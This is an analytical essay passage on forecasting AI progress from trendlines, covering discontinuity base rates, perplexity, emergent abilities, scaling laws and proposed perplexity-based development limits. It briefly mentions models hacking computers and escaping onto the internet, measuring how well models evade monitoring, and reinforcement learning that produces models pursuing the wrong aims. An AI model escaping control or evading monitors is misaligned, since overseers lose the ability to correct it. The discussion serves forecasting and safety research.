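The last objection resembles Gwern's complaint, which Sempere said doesn't apply to a survey that easily found leaps. That answer is fair about the count, but it doesn't show that the count measures what matters to the people the leaps affect.

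Individual entries are also open to dispute. One of the twelve big leaps is the MOSFET, a type of transistor that is now the basis of computer chips. Critics pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than the type it replaced, and that growth in the amount of computing a dollar could buy hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. Sempere suspected that an enthusiast for discontinuities would see too many of them.

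### AI Impacts on human-level AI

AI Impacts wrote its page on AGI in 2018, before the larger count was complete. It reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a leap around human level. It left the question open but found none of the arguments convincing enough to put the probability of a leap above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies".

One argument for sudden jumps in AI is that humans became far more successful than other apes after a short period of separate evolution, so perhaps a small improvement in a brain or a program can produce an enormous gain. AI Impacts replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans excel at, such as physics, so the rapid gain may only show that selection had finally begun to affect them. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to greater individual intelligence.

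Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, so whoever finds it would make most of the progress in one step. AI Impacts answered that people have found many simple ideas before and that few of them caused jumps.

The intelligence explosion argument holds that AI will help to improve AI, with each improvement making the next one easier. AI Impacts pointed out that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough to dominate everything else. People who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes compare AI with nuclear weapons. Grace explained in 2015 that they are referring to the start of a chain reaction rather than the leap in explosive power. A pile of uranium turns from almost inert to violently reactive when someone adds a little more fuel, because the chain reaction begins to sustain itself.

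The later findings most affect the argument from thresholds. Steady improvement in boats can suddenly make the next island reachable, and AI might likewise become useful all at once. AI Impacts gave a partly economic reply. If a gun firing at 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times as much as a slower one, makers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on it and would build it early, so speed would jump but value for money would not. The group added that it knew of few large discontinuities of any kind. Two years later it had found 14 that were both large and robust, and the plane and the missile were both examples of steady progress crossing a threshold.

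The 2018 page relied on about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and several of its replies depend on such events being rare. The 2020 count doesn't overturn the page's conclusion, since 0.1% a year is still low, but it makes "extremely low" hard to defend and weakens those replies.

### Does the rate carry over to AI?

A base rate from bridges, ships and explosives is useful only if AI resembles them in the relevant way. The best short debate about this is in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a sequel to the exchange Gwern commented on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the base rate, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued against it.

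Shah thought that if new discoveries in many different fields have seldom had a large immediate impact, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. For AI, Shah started from a 5% chance of an abrupt leap and was ready to change it on learning the details. Shah compared this to guessing whether a stranger has a fake skeleton hidden at home. Most people don't, so a low probability is right until one learns that the stranger runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah knew of no comparable fact about AI.

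Bensinger asked Shah to imagine that in 1800 a trustworthy alien announced that an entirely new kind of physics would one day produce bombs that could destroy a city, and to estimate the chance that the first such bomb would also destroy the Earth. Bensinger argued that the history of boat and building sizes would be "a negligible input" to that estimate, and that even rough physical reasoning would be more useful. Because humans have already shown what general intelligence can do, Bensinger thought it was irrelevant how often technologies in general jump ahead of their trends.

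Richard Ngo, another participant, took a position between them. He granted that facts about intelligence and facts about ships may have little in common, but thought history could still show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies.

AI Impacts' findings give Shah some further support. Jumps were concentrated in features such as size, which are rarely the whole purpose of a product. The 16 trends that measured such features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 had 0.7. Of the six trends that came close to measuring what a product was for, two had a discontinuity, and neither discontinuity was large. AI Impacts suggests this is because people search hard for improvements when they care about a result, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. AI researchers have worked hard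 on chess ratings and image errors, and neither showed a substantial jump. But two AI trends are very few, and the image record could hardly have shown a substantial jump.

Shah also pointed out, in a later comment on Sempere's figures, that a field can have a 24% chance of a big leap at some time in its history and a much lower chance of one at a particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI. The base rate is therefore much more reliable for predicting whether an established metric will stay near its trendline for the next few years than for predicting what the first AI of a new kind would be able to do.

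Bensinger's case is strongest where a new technology works differently from everything on the chart, as the atomic bomb did. Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" should move the estimate away from 5% and that it makes past cases harder to use. They disagreed over whether human-level AI would be such a departure. Shah saw no reason to think the human brain is a different kind of thing from existing neural networks, and expected larger versions of those networks to reach human level fairly smoothly. Bensinger allowed that this might be true, but held that it could be established only by facts about brains and computers, not by a list of a hundred past technologies, such as steam engines and telescopes, whose first versions were unimpressive.

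## Does the metric track what you want to know?

Even if the base rate is sound and an established metric will probably stay near its trendline for the next few years, that helps a forecaster only if the metric tracks what they want to forecast. Gwern's main example of a metric that doesn't was perplexity.

### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers test the model on text it was not trained on by checking the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

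If a model gives the correct words in a four-word phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits per word, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers can also divide the bits by the number of characters, so 8 bits for a 20-character phrase is 0.4 bits per character. A third measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average itself, usually calculated with natural logarithms, which gives 1.39 in this example. All three fall as prediction improves.

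Small differences in average bits per character add up over a passage. At 0.90 bits per character, a 100-character sentence takes 90 bits to encode, and at 0.80 it takes 80. Each bit saved doubles the probability a model gives the sentence, so the second model gives it a probability about a thousand times higher. A modest-looking step on the chart can therefore be a large improvement in prediction, but the chart doesn't show what that improvement is good for.

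### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

The chart that showed GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of trend came from Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus. It plotted results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used as a standard test. A lead that small did not explain GPT-3's fame, so Barnett suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing it, though he later took back the word "marketing".

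Gwern replied that OpenAI had simply posted a paper, which many early readers found disappointing. The excitement came from the model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples typed into it, with no further training. Gwern judged a model at 0.95 bits per character to be a toy, one at 0.90 still largely useless, and one at 0.80 useful, and thought nobody could have predicted these differences from the numbers beforehand.

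Gwern then imagined an interview with someone who forecasts AI from this line. The interviewer asks at how many bits per character a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), and how large a model must be before it learns from a few examples. Other questions are which ability will come after programming and how much money another 0.01 bits is worth. The forecaster can't answer any of these. He can only extend the line and estimate how much computing time it would take to push it lower. When pressed on why perplexity is the right metric, he admits that people settled on it after noticing that models with lower perplexity were better.

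Gwern made an exception for games. A chess or Go rating measures how often a player wins, which is the purpose of playing, so a smooth rating trend is evidence about what people want to know. Perplexity is only a proxy for that, and Gwern knew of no equivalent rating for dangerous abilities. The available tests of practical skills were "all wildly jumpy".

Someone in the thread called the interview a strawman, since people who extrapolate usually do it for the tasks they care about. This is partly fair, and the record of such forecasts is discussed below. A commenter gave a better defence of perplexity by comparing it to Moore's law. People could infer from a chart of transistor density that more surprising progress was coming, even though they couldn't have used it to predict when the iPhone would appear, and anyone who understood what transistors were for could see that billions of them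 on a chip would matter. The commenter also argued that perplexity was not an arbitrary choice, because Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by how well they imitate a person in conversation, and predicting human text is a graded version of that test that even weak programs can take.

If that defence is right, the perplexity trendline supports a forecast that models will keep gaining abilities, but not a forecast of which abilities or when. Those were the questions in Gwern's interview.

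### What would count as a jump?

Yudkowsky took up Gwern's point. He considered the trendline argument a shell game, in which people respond to jumps in AI's visible abilities by finding an underlying measure that stayed smooth, then conclude that future AI will arrive gradually too. He said that even as the world ended, there might be smooth underlying trendlines that somebody could point to afterwards. To forecast the jumps from those lines, someone would need to have watched the same history on a few other planets and learned where on the line each jump falls.

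Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast things people care about, such as the money AI earns, the jobs it does and its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). He said Yudkowsky could name other measures if those were wrong, but that he would remain sceptical if Yudkowsky could name none. In another reply, Yudkowsky was pressed to predict a specific discontinuity, define it exactly and offer a bet.

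Yudkowsky admitted that he found it much harder to choose the right milestone in advance than in hindsight. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had shocked him, and GPT-3 had shocked him further, but "useful without retraining" is a poor basis for a bet. He and Christiano did later find something to bet on, the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's position can be tested, but the tests might miss the event that matters. Yudkowsky's position is about that event, but critics can check little of it until the event happens.

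Barnett thought it suspicious that jumps always seem to happen in things that are hard to measure, while easily measured things change smoothly. He also pointed to an everyday quality that perplexity did track. For a paper on its 2020 chatbot, Meena, Google asked people to judge whether the bot's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and the combined score rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell.

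One commenter answered Barnett with the example of arithmetic, which is easy to measure but still appeared abruptly in GPT-3. The commenter thought most abilities improve along an S-curve, but that laboratories enlarge their models in big steps, so a new model can be halfway up the curve when its predecessor was at the bottom. A chatbot's general good sense has no such threshold, because a slightly better model gives slightly better replies. A forecaster therefore has to ask how the ability in question depends on the quantity that follows a smooth trend.

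### From a smooth quantity to a sudden one

Multi-digit arithmetic, like most useful work, takes several steps that must all be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 0.11 when *p* is 0.8, 0.35 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.90 when *p* is 0.99.

The table below shows a made-up model whose error rate on a single step halves every year, so its trendline is straight on a logarithmic scale.

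| Year | Error on one step | Ten steps all right | A hundred steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 7 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |

Anyone tracking only the hundred-step task would see four years of failure and might conclude that the approach didn't work. Three years later, the model succeeds on that task more often than not. If the developer released models only in years 2 and 5, users would see the success rate on the ten-step task rise from 11% to 78% in a single release.

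The jump is still predictable for someone who knows the error rate and the length of the task. A model has even odds of completing a ten-step task when its error per step falls to about 6.7%, and a hundred-step task when it falls to about 0.7%. If error halves every year, the model reaches even odds on the longer task a little over three years after the shorter one. Real tasks are harder to predict, because models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, and nobody knows how many steps it takes to break into a computer network. Gwern's forecaster had the equivalent of the second column but none of the information needed to fill in the others.

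Game ratings can be used to predict results against a given opponent. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%, an equal player 50%, and a player 400 points above 91%. The human champion's rating is on the same scale as the program's, so a forecaster can draw it as a horizontal line and see when the program's trendline crosses it. One participant in the 2021 thread asked for a similar way to mark the level on the perplexity chart at which a language model becomes worth paying for.

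### Emergent abilities

The dispute soon moved into the research literature. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They collected dozens of examples. For instance, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

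Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer and one that gives credit only for picking the right option. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, improvement was gradual. They also ran far more test questions and found that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance, where a short test had shown zero. They could also make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

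This is the same effect as in the ten-step calculation, with each digit of the answer as a step. It refutes the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size. It weakens Gwern's argument much less, because the harsh scoring rule often matches what people want. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with four digits out of five correct. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models' loss improved on tasks where their scores were still no better than guessing, but they added that this didn't show at what size the scores would rise.

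Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a reason to look at partial credit. If a model fails every question but its wrong answers are getting closer to correct, it may soon succeed, and a chart of pass rates won't show that progress.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, came closer to what Gwern's interviewer wanted. The researchers trained models of various sizes on various amounts of data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks they tried, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a particular value and then rose, even under smooth scoring rules. Loss can therefore mark where an ability begins, but the researchers found each threshold by training models on both sides of it, which a forecaster cannot do for models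 that don't exist yet.

### Predicting one test from others

Another option is to plot test scores instead of perplexity, as Christiano proposed. But a test gives a useful trend only while scores are well above chance and well below the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which gave little sign that GPT-4 would reach 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4o then scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. That leaves little room to show further improvement, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

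Scores on one test are also a poor guide to scores on another. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 score fairly well, but could not have foreseen from it that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. That take-off was also misleading, because by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

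Researchers have responded by putting many tests on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does it by the time a task takes a human expert. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results statistically, and Anthropic has adapted the method for its own models. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the technique, item response theory, which comes from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

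1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with ability 2 would get 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 12% on a test of difficulty 4. If ability then rose by one point a year, the score on the harder test would go from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. A steady line in ability therefore predicts when scores on a particular test will start to climb, as the Elo line does for a game. The method also works when some models haven't taken every test.

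This answers some of the points in Gwern's interview. Someone with such an index could have forecast a date for Winograd schemas if a few models had already got some of them right. The index can't place a test that every model fails completely, or one that nobody has written, because it estimates a test's difficulty from models' results. It also reduces a model's abilities to one number, so two models with equal numbers may be good at quite different things.

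### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Five years after the exchange over GPT-3, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI development. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging AI companies to agree on shared measures of progress. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that no developer should go past a given limit until it could show adequate safeguards. It suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure. The first limit would concern whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. PYMNTS' *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor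 a date.

Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives log-perplexity figures for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, together with the abilities that came with them.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
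| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | "I don't know what those capabilities will be" |

The numbers measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal code. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. Over that small drop, the models went from chatting to solving problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for years.

Gwern's interviewer would finally get an answer for the first three rows, though Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at those values. For the fourth row, the essay predicts only that the abilities will be transformative and that nobody may be testing for them yet. When the figures came out, Yudkowsky repeated his old point that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki guesses by analogy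 that, since the mathematical results came in a rush, a similar rush of discoveries about how to train models is conceivable as soon as 2027. That guess depends very little on the perplexity line.

The table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once over those years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much of the link between lower loss and better mathematics simply reflects that general improvement. The table covers only three abilities in one company's models, so it can't answer his question.

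OpenAI's figures also undermine an assumption that both sides made in 2021, that perplexity falls smoothly. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Models became far more capable during the flat stretch, mostly through training after the text-prediction stage. A forecaster in late 2025 who had only the perplexity figures would have concluded that the field had nearly stagnated, and would have been wrong about both what the models could do and where perplexity was heading. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's own work.

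Part of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 400 bits. Its loss per token is 1.6 bits if the passage is split into 250 tokens and 2.0 bits if it is split into 200, though the model predicts the passage equally well. If the newer models use longer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates their progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible because the sample of text was small.

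Bits per byte would remove this problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using it. For now, Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. Most companies don't have that text or those tokens. Anthropic published its loss curve in December, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because their heights come from different data and units.

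Loss also has a floor above zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller gains to mean larger leaps as models approach it. The same drop in loss could therefore be an enormous advance or a moderate one. If the floor for this text were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 15%.

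### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he finds three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out half of the process. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and loss measures how well that went. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as an assistant should. Anthropic scores finished models with its internal version of Epoch's index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI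 models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

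Loss could still be a meaningful measure despite the results in the table. OpenAI used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer more or less directly. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss scores ten points higher. This fits Pachocki's view that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. OpenAI had already listed among perplexity's weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases capability without changing perplexity. The two scientists agree on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether pretraining loss is a good enough basis for a limit when later training can make a model so much more capable.

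Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. A company could avoid a limit based on loss with little effort by changing its training so that the figure got worse without making the model any weaker. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Gwern's forecaster never had this problem, since nobody gained by making a Penn Treebank score look worse. Anyone using perplexity to forecast AI after a limit took effect would have to account for it, because the old trend came from companies that were trying to lower the number.

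The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track how capable a model is once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to the questions in Gwern's interview, and two of them concern the dangers that make people want forecasts. But they are new, which is a drawback for forecasters. Perplexity figures go back decades on some texts, whereas a measure of how well models evade monitoring has only a few recent values to draw a line through.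 AlexNet's trendline had the same problem in 2012.

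## Why does the line stay straight?

Even with a long record and a well-chosen metric, a forecast from a trendline depends on whatever has been moving the metric, which the chart doesn't show. Gwern also complains that people who extend trendlines seldom ask what that is, and compares "the trend continued because the trend continued" to "calories in, calories out", which is true but doesn't explain why someone is gaining weight.

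### Stacked sigmoids

Gwern uses the phrase "stacked sigmoids" for progress made by a series of methods that each improve and then level off. The record keeps rising if a better method is already improving when the old one reaches its limits, and stalls if none is ready. A chart of the best result each year doesn't show the change of method.

Error on ImageNet kept falling only because neural networks replaced support vector machines. But nobody knows how much further support vector machines could have improved, because the evidence that they had reached their limit comes from one disappointing year, and hardly anyone tried to improve them afterwards.

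Go is a better example, because the older programs had a longer record. From the mid-2000s the best ones used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position, partly at random, and favouring the moves that win most often. According to Gwern, these programs had stagnated before 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo, which added neural networks to the search, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Someone can draw one line through the ratings of the older programs and AlphaGo and call AlphaGo a continuation of the trend. But Gwern points out that programs using tree search alone were still nowhere near human champions in 2021.

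Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over the same case. One noted that AlphaGo's parts, including tree search, convolutional networks and the use of graphics chips, had all appeared in public papers years earlier. DeepMind's achievement was to combine them, perhaps in many small steps that only its staff saw. Another reader thought that counting such unseen steps made the idea of smooth progress useless. DeepMind's internal ratings over about four years might well form a smooth curve, this reader argued, but computer Go had a 54-year history, and people can always find some slice of the data afterwards that fits a line.

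Sometimes no new method arrives to continue the trend. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology. Each generation, such as propellers or turbojets, improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour (2,200 miles an hour), and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. If the record had kept rising at the pace AI Impacts measured for the years after 1956, it would now be above 8,000 miles an hour.

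### A product of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put this picture into mathematics. They assume that an AI system's capability is the product of several component technologies, such as the underlying language model and the training that teaches it to reason, because each makes the others more valuable. Every component follows the standard S-curve

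σ(*t*) = e^*t* ÷ (1 + e^*t*)

which is 0.02 at *t* = −4, 0.5 at its midpoint *t* = 0, and 0.98 at *t* = 4. With *k* components whose midpoints are α years apart, capability in year *x* is

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α)

They prove that if α is at least 2, this product passes through three phases. Until year 0, it grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(*kx*) to within a factor of five. From then until the last midpoint, it grows more and more slowly. After the last midpoint, it is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can at most quadruple.

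A component multiplies capability by about e, or 2.7, every year while it is well below its midpoint, and adds almost nothing once it is well past it. The growth rate depends on how many components are still growing. With three, capability multiplies by about 20 (e³) a year at first, then by about 7, then by 2.7, and then it levels off.

Gwern's straight line requires a slightly different model, in which each new method has no effect until it arrives, then multiplies the score by ten, with the gain spread along an S-curve. The score in year *x* is then 10 raised to the sum of the S-curves instead of their product. The table compares two-year growth in the two versions for three methods with midpoints in years 4, 8 and 12.

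| Years | Theorem's product | Three tenfold methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | ×225 | ×2.5 |
| 4 to 6 | ×86 | ×3.0 |
| 6 to 8 | ×34 | ×3.1 |
| 8 to 10 | ×12 | ×3.1 |
| 10 to 12 | ×4.7 | ×3.0 |
| 12 to 14 | ×1.8 | ×2.5 |
| 14 to 16 | ×1.1 | ×1.3 |

In the middle column, growth slows from the start, so a careful observer would see the line bend on a logarithmic chart long before it went flat. In the last column, the line is almost perfectly straight from year 4 to year 12, then flattens within about four years.

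Suppose we add a fourth tenfold method with its midpoint in year 16. In year 12, the score is 316 with the fourth method and 303 without it, a 4% difference that ordinary noise could easily hide. By year 16, the score is more than three times as high with the fourth method. A forecaster in year 12 therefore can't rely on past scores to tell which case applies, and has to find out whether anybody is working on a fourth method and how well it is going.

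Ge and colleagues acknowledge that validating their multiplicative assumption would take substantial work. Their theorem also treats every future component as growing exponentially from the outset, which is hard to picture for a technology nobody has invented. The theorem does show that past exponential growth is compatible with a plateau soon, but not whether AI is near one. They tried to answer that question by fitting curves to METR's data.

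### Computing power

Some of the straightness comes from the choice of scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that anyone can turn a metric that grows linearly into one that grows exponentially, or the reverse, by rescaling it. A chess rating that rises 50 points a year is a straight line, but the corresponding odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a third every year. A forecaster who picks the scale after seeing the data can straighten almost any steady rise, so a straight line is evidence of regularity only if it stays straight after the scale is fixed.

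The best-documented cause of steady progress in AI is the growth of computing power. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train each of 123 milestone AI systems. Before 2010 that number doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every six months, so training compute went from growing around 1.5 times a year to more than 4 times a year. They found no noticeable jump in compute when the growth rate changed.

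This break came at about the same time as the one on ImageNet, and each probably contributed to the other. Neural networks could turn extra computing power into better results, which gave people a reason to buy more of it.

Better chips alone can't sustain growth at that pace. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of three has to come mostly from higher spending, though some can come from longer training runs. Tripling a budget every year for ten years turns $1 million into $59 billion. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that judged the pace unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty. The growth would end when investors stopped expecting the next increase in spending to pay for itself, or when factories and power stations could not keep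 up.

Even this trend is less certain than it looks. Estimates of the doubling time in overlapping periods range from 3.4 months, for 2012 to 2018, to more than two years, for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the spread to small samples and to a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onwards, which earlier analysts had grouped with other models. The computing power used for these very large models doubled only about every ten months, though that estimate rests on 16 models. Their data end in 2022.

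### Scaling laws

More computing power produces a smooth line only if performance responds smoothly to it. Scaling laws describe that response with fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known ones in 2020. The usual form is a power law, in which this error is proportional to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a small constant.

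Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured an α of 0.083 on the Pythia family of language models, close to the 0.076 earlier researchers had found. At 0.083, doubling a model's size cuts its loss by 5.6%, and halving the loss requires a model about 4,200 times larger.

To get a trendline over time, a forecaster must combine the scaling law with the rate at which models grow. If developers quadruple model size every year, this law gives an 11% fall in loss a year. If they only double it, the fall is 5.6%. Both rates give a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If developers stop enlarging their models, the line goes flat, even though the scaling law still holds.

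In the 2021 discussion, Matthew Barnett asked why Gwern accepted straight lines with computing power on the horizontal axis but not straight lines over time. One good reason is that developers choose how much computing power to use, so they can test a scaling law by training a larger model. Testing a line over time requires waiting, and the passage of time doesn't itself improve a model.

Scaling laws can fail too. Michaud and colleagues fitted their exponent to the six smallest Pythia models and left out the largest, which did not fit the curve. A participant in the 2021 discussion expected GPT-3's trendline to break eventually if the data did not change, because the unpredictable part of human text would come to make up most of the remaining error.

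### Many small jumps

Michaud and colleagues also proposed a reason for the power law. They suppose that networks learn in pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

Suppose the *k*th most common piece is useful 1/*k*² as often as the most common one, so the tenth is useful a hundredth as often. A network that has learned the first 10 pieces lacks what it needs on 5.8% of examples. With 20 pieces the share is 3.0%, and with 40 it is 1.5%. Each doubling of the number of pieces roughly halves this share, so it follows a power law even though the network learns each piece abruptly.

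The researchers tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. In each subtask, a network saw 100 binary digits and had to work out whether the sum of a particular three was odd. Networks below roughly a certain size failed at a given subtask and larger ones succeeded, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as the networks grew.

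Language models gave less tidy results. Loss dropped sharply at one model size for some words in a text, but for most words it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting these words draws on several pieces of knowledge. This pattern fits the theory but would also fit others. A rival account, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), assumes the same discrete skills but has networks learn them one after another, like falling dominoes. It gives the same exponent for model size as for training steps, whereas the quanta model gives a larger exponent for size. Equal exponents seem closer to published measurements, but the paper does not claim that the domino account fully describes scaling.

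More recent evidence also supports the general idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by group of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show up in the average.

In the same 2021 comment, Gwern had already guessed at a similar explanation, that the perplexity curve is smooth because hundreds or thousands of sigmoids average out. Averaging explains why the line is straight and gives some reason to expect it to continue, since a model with thousands of rarer pieces still to learn is unlikely to stall on any one of them. It also explains why the line predicts particular abilities so poorly. The smoothing would fail if one piece accounted for a large share of the remaining error, or if only a few pieces were left.

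### Effort that follows the record

People can also keep a line straight by adjusting how hard they work, as Alexander described in *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). Some people had argued that the US Clean Air Act did nothing, because air pollution fell at the same rate before and after it. Alexander noticed that the same reasoning would show that no invention ever mattered to Moore's law, since none bent the line.

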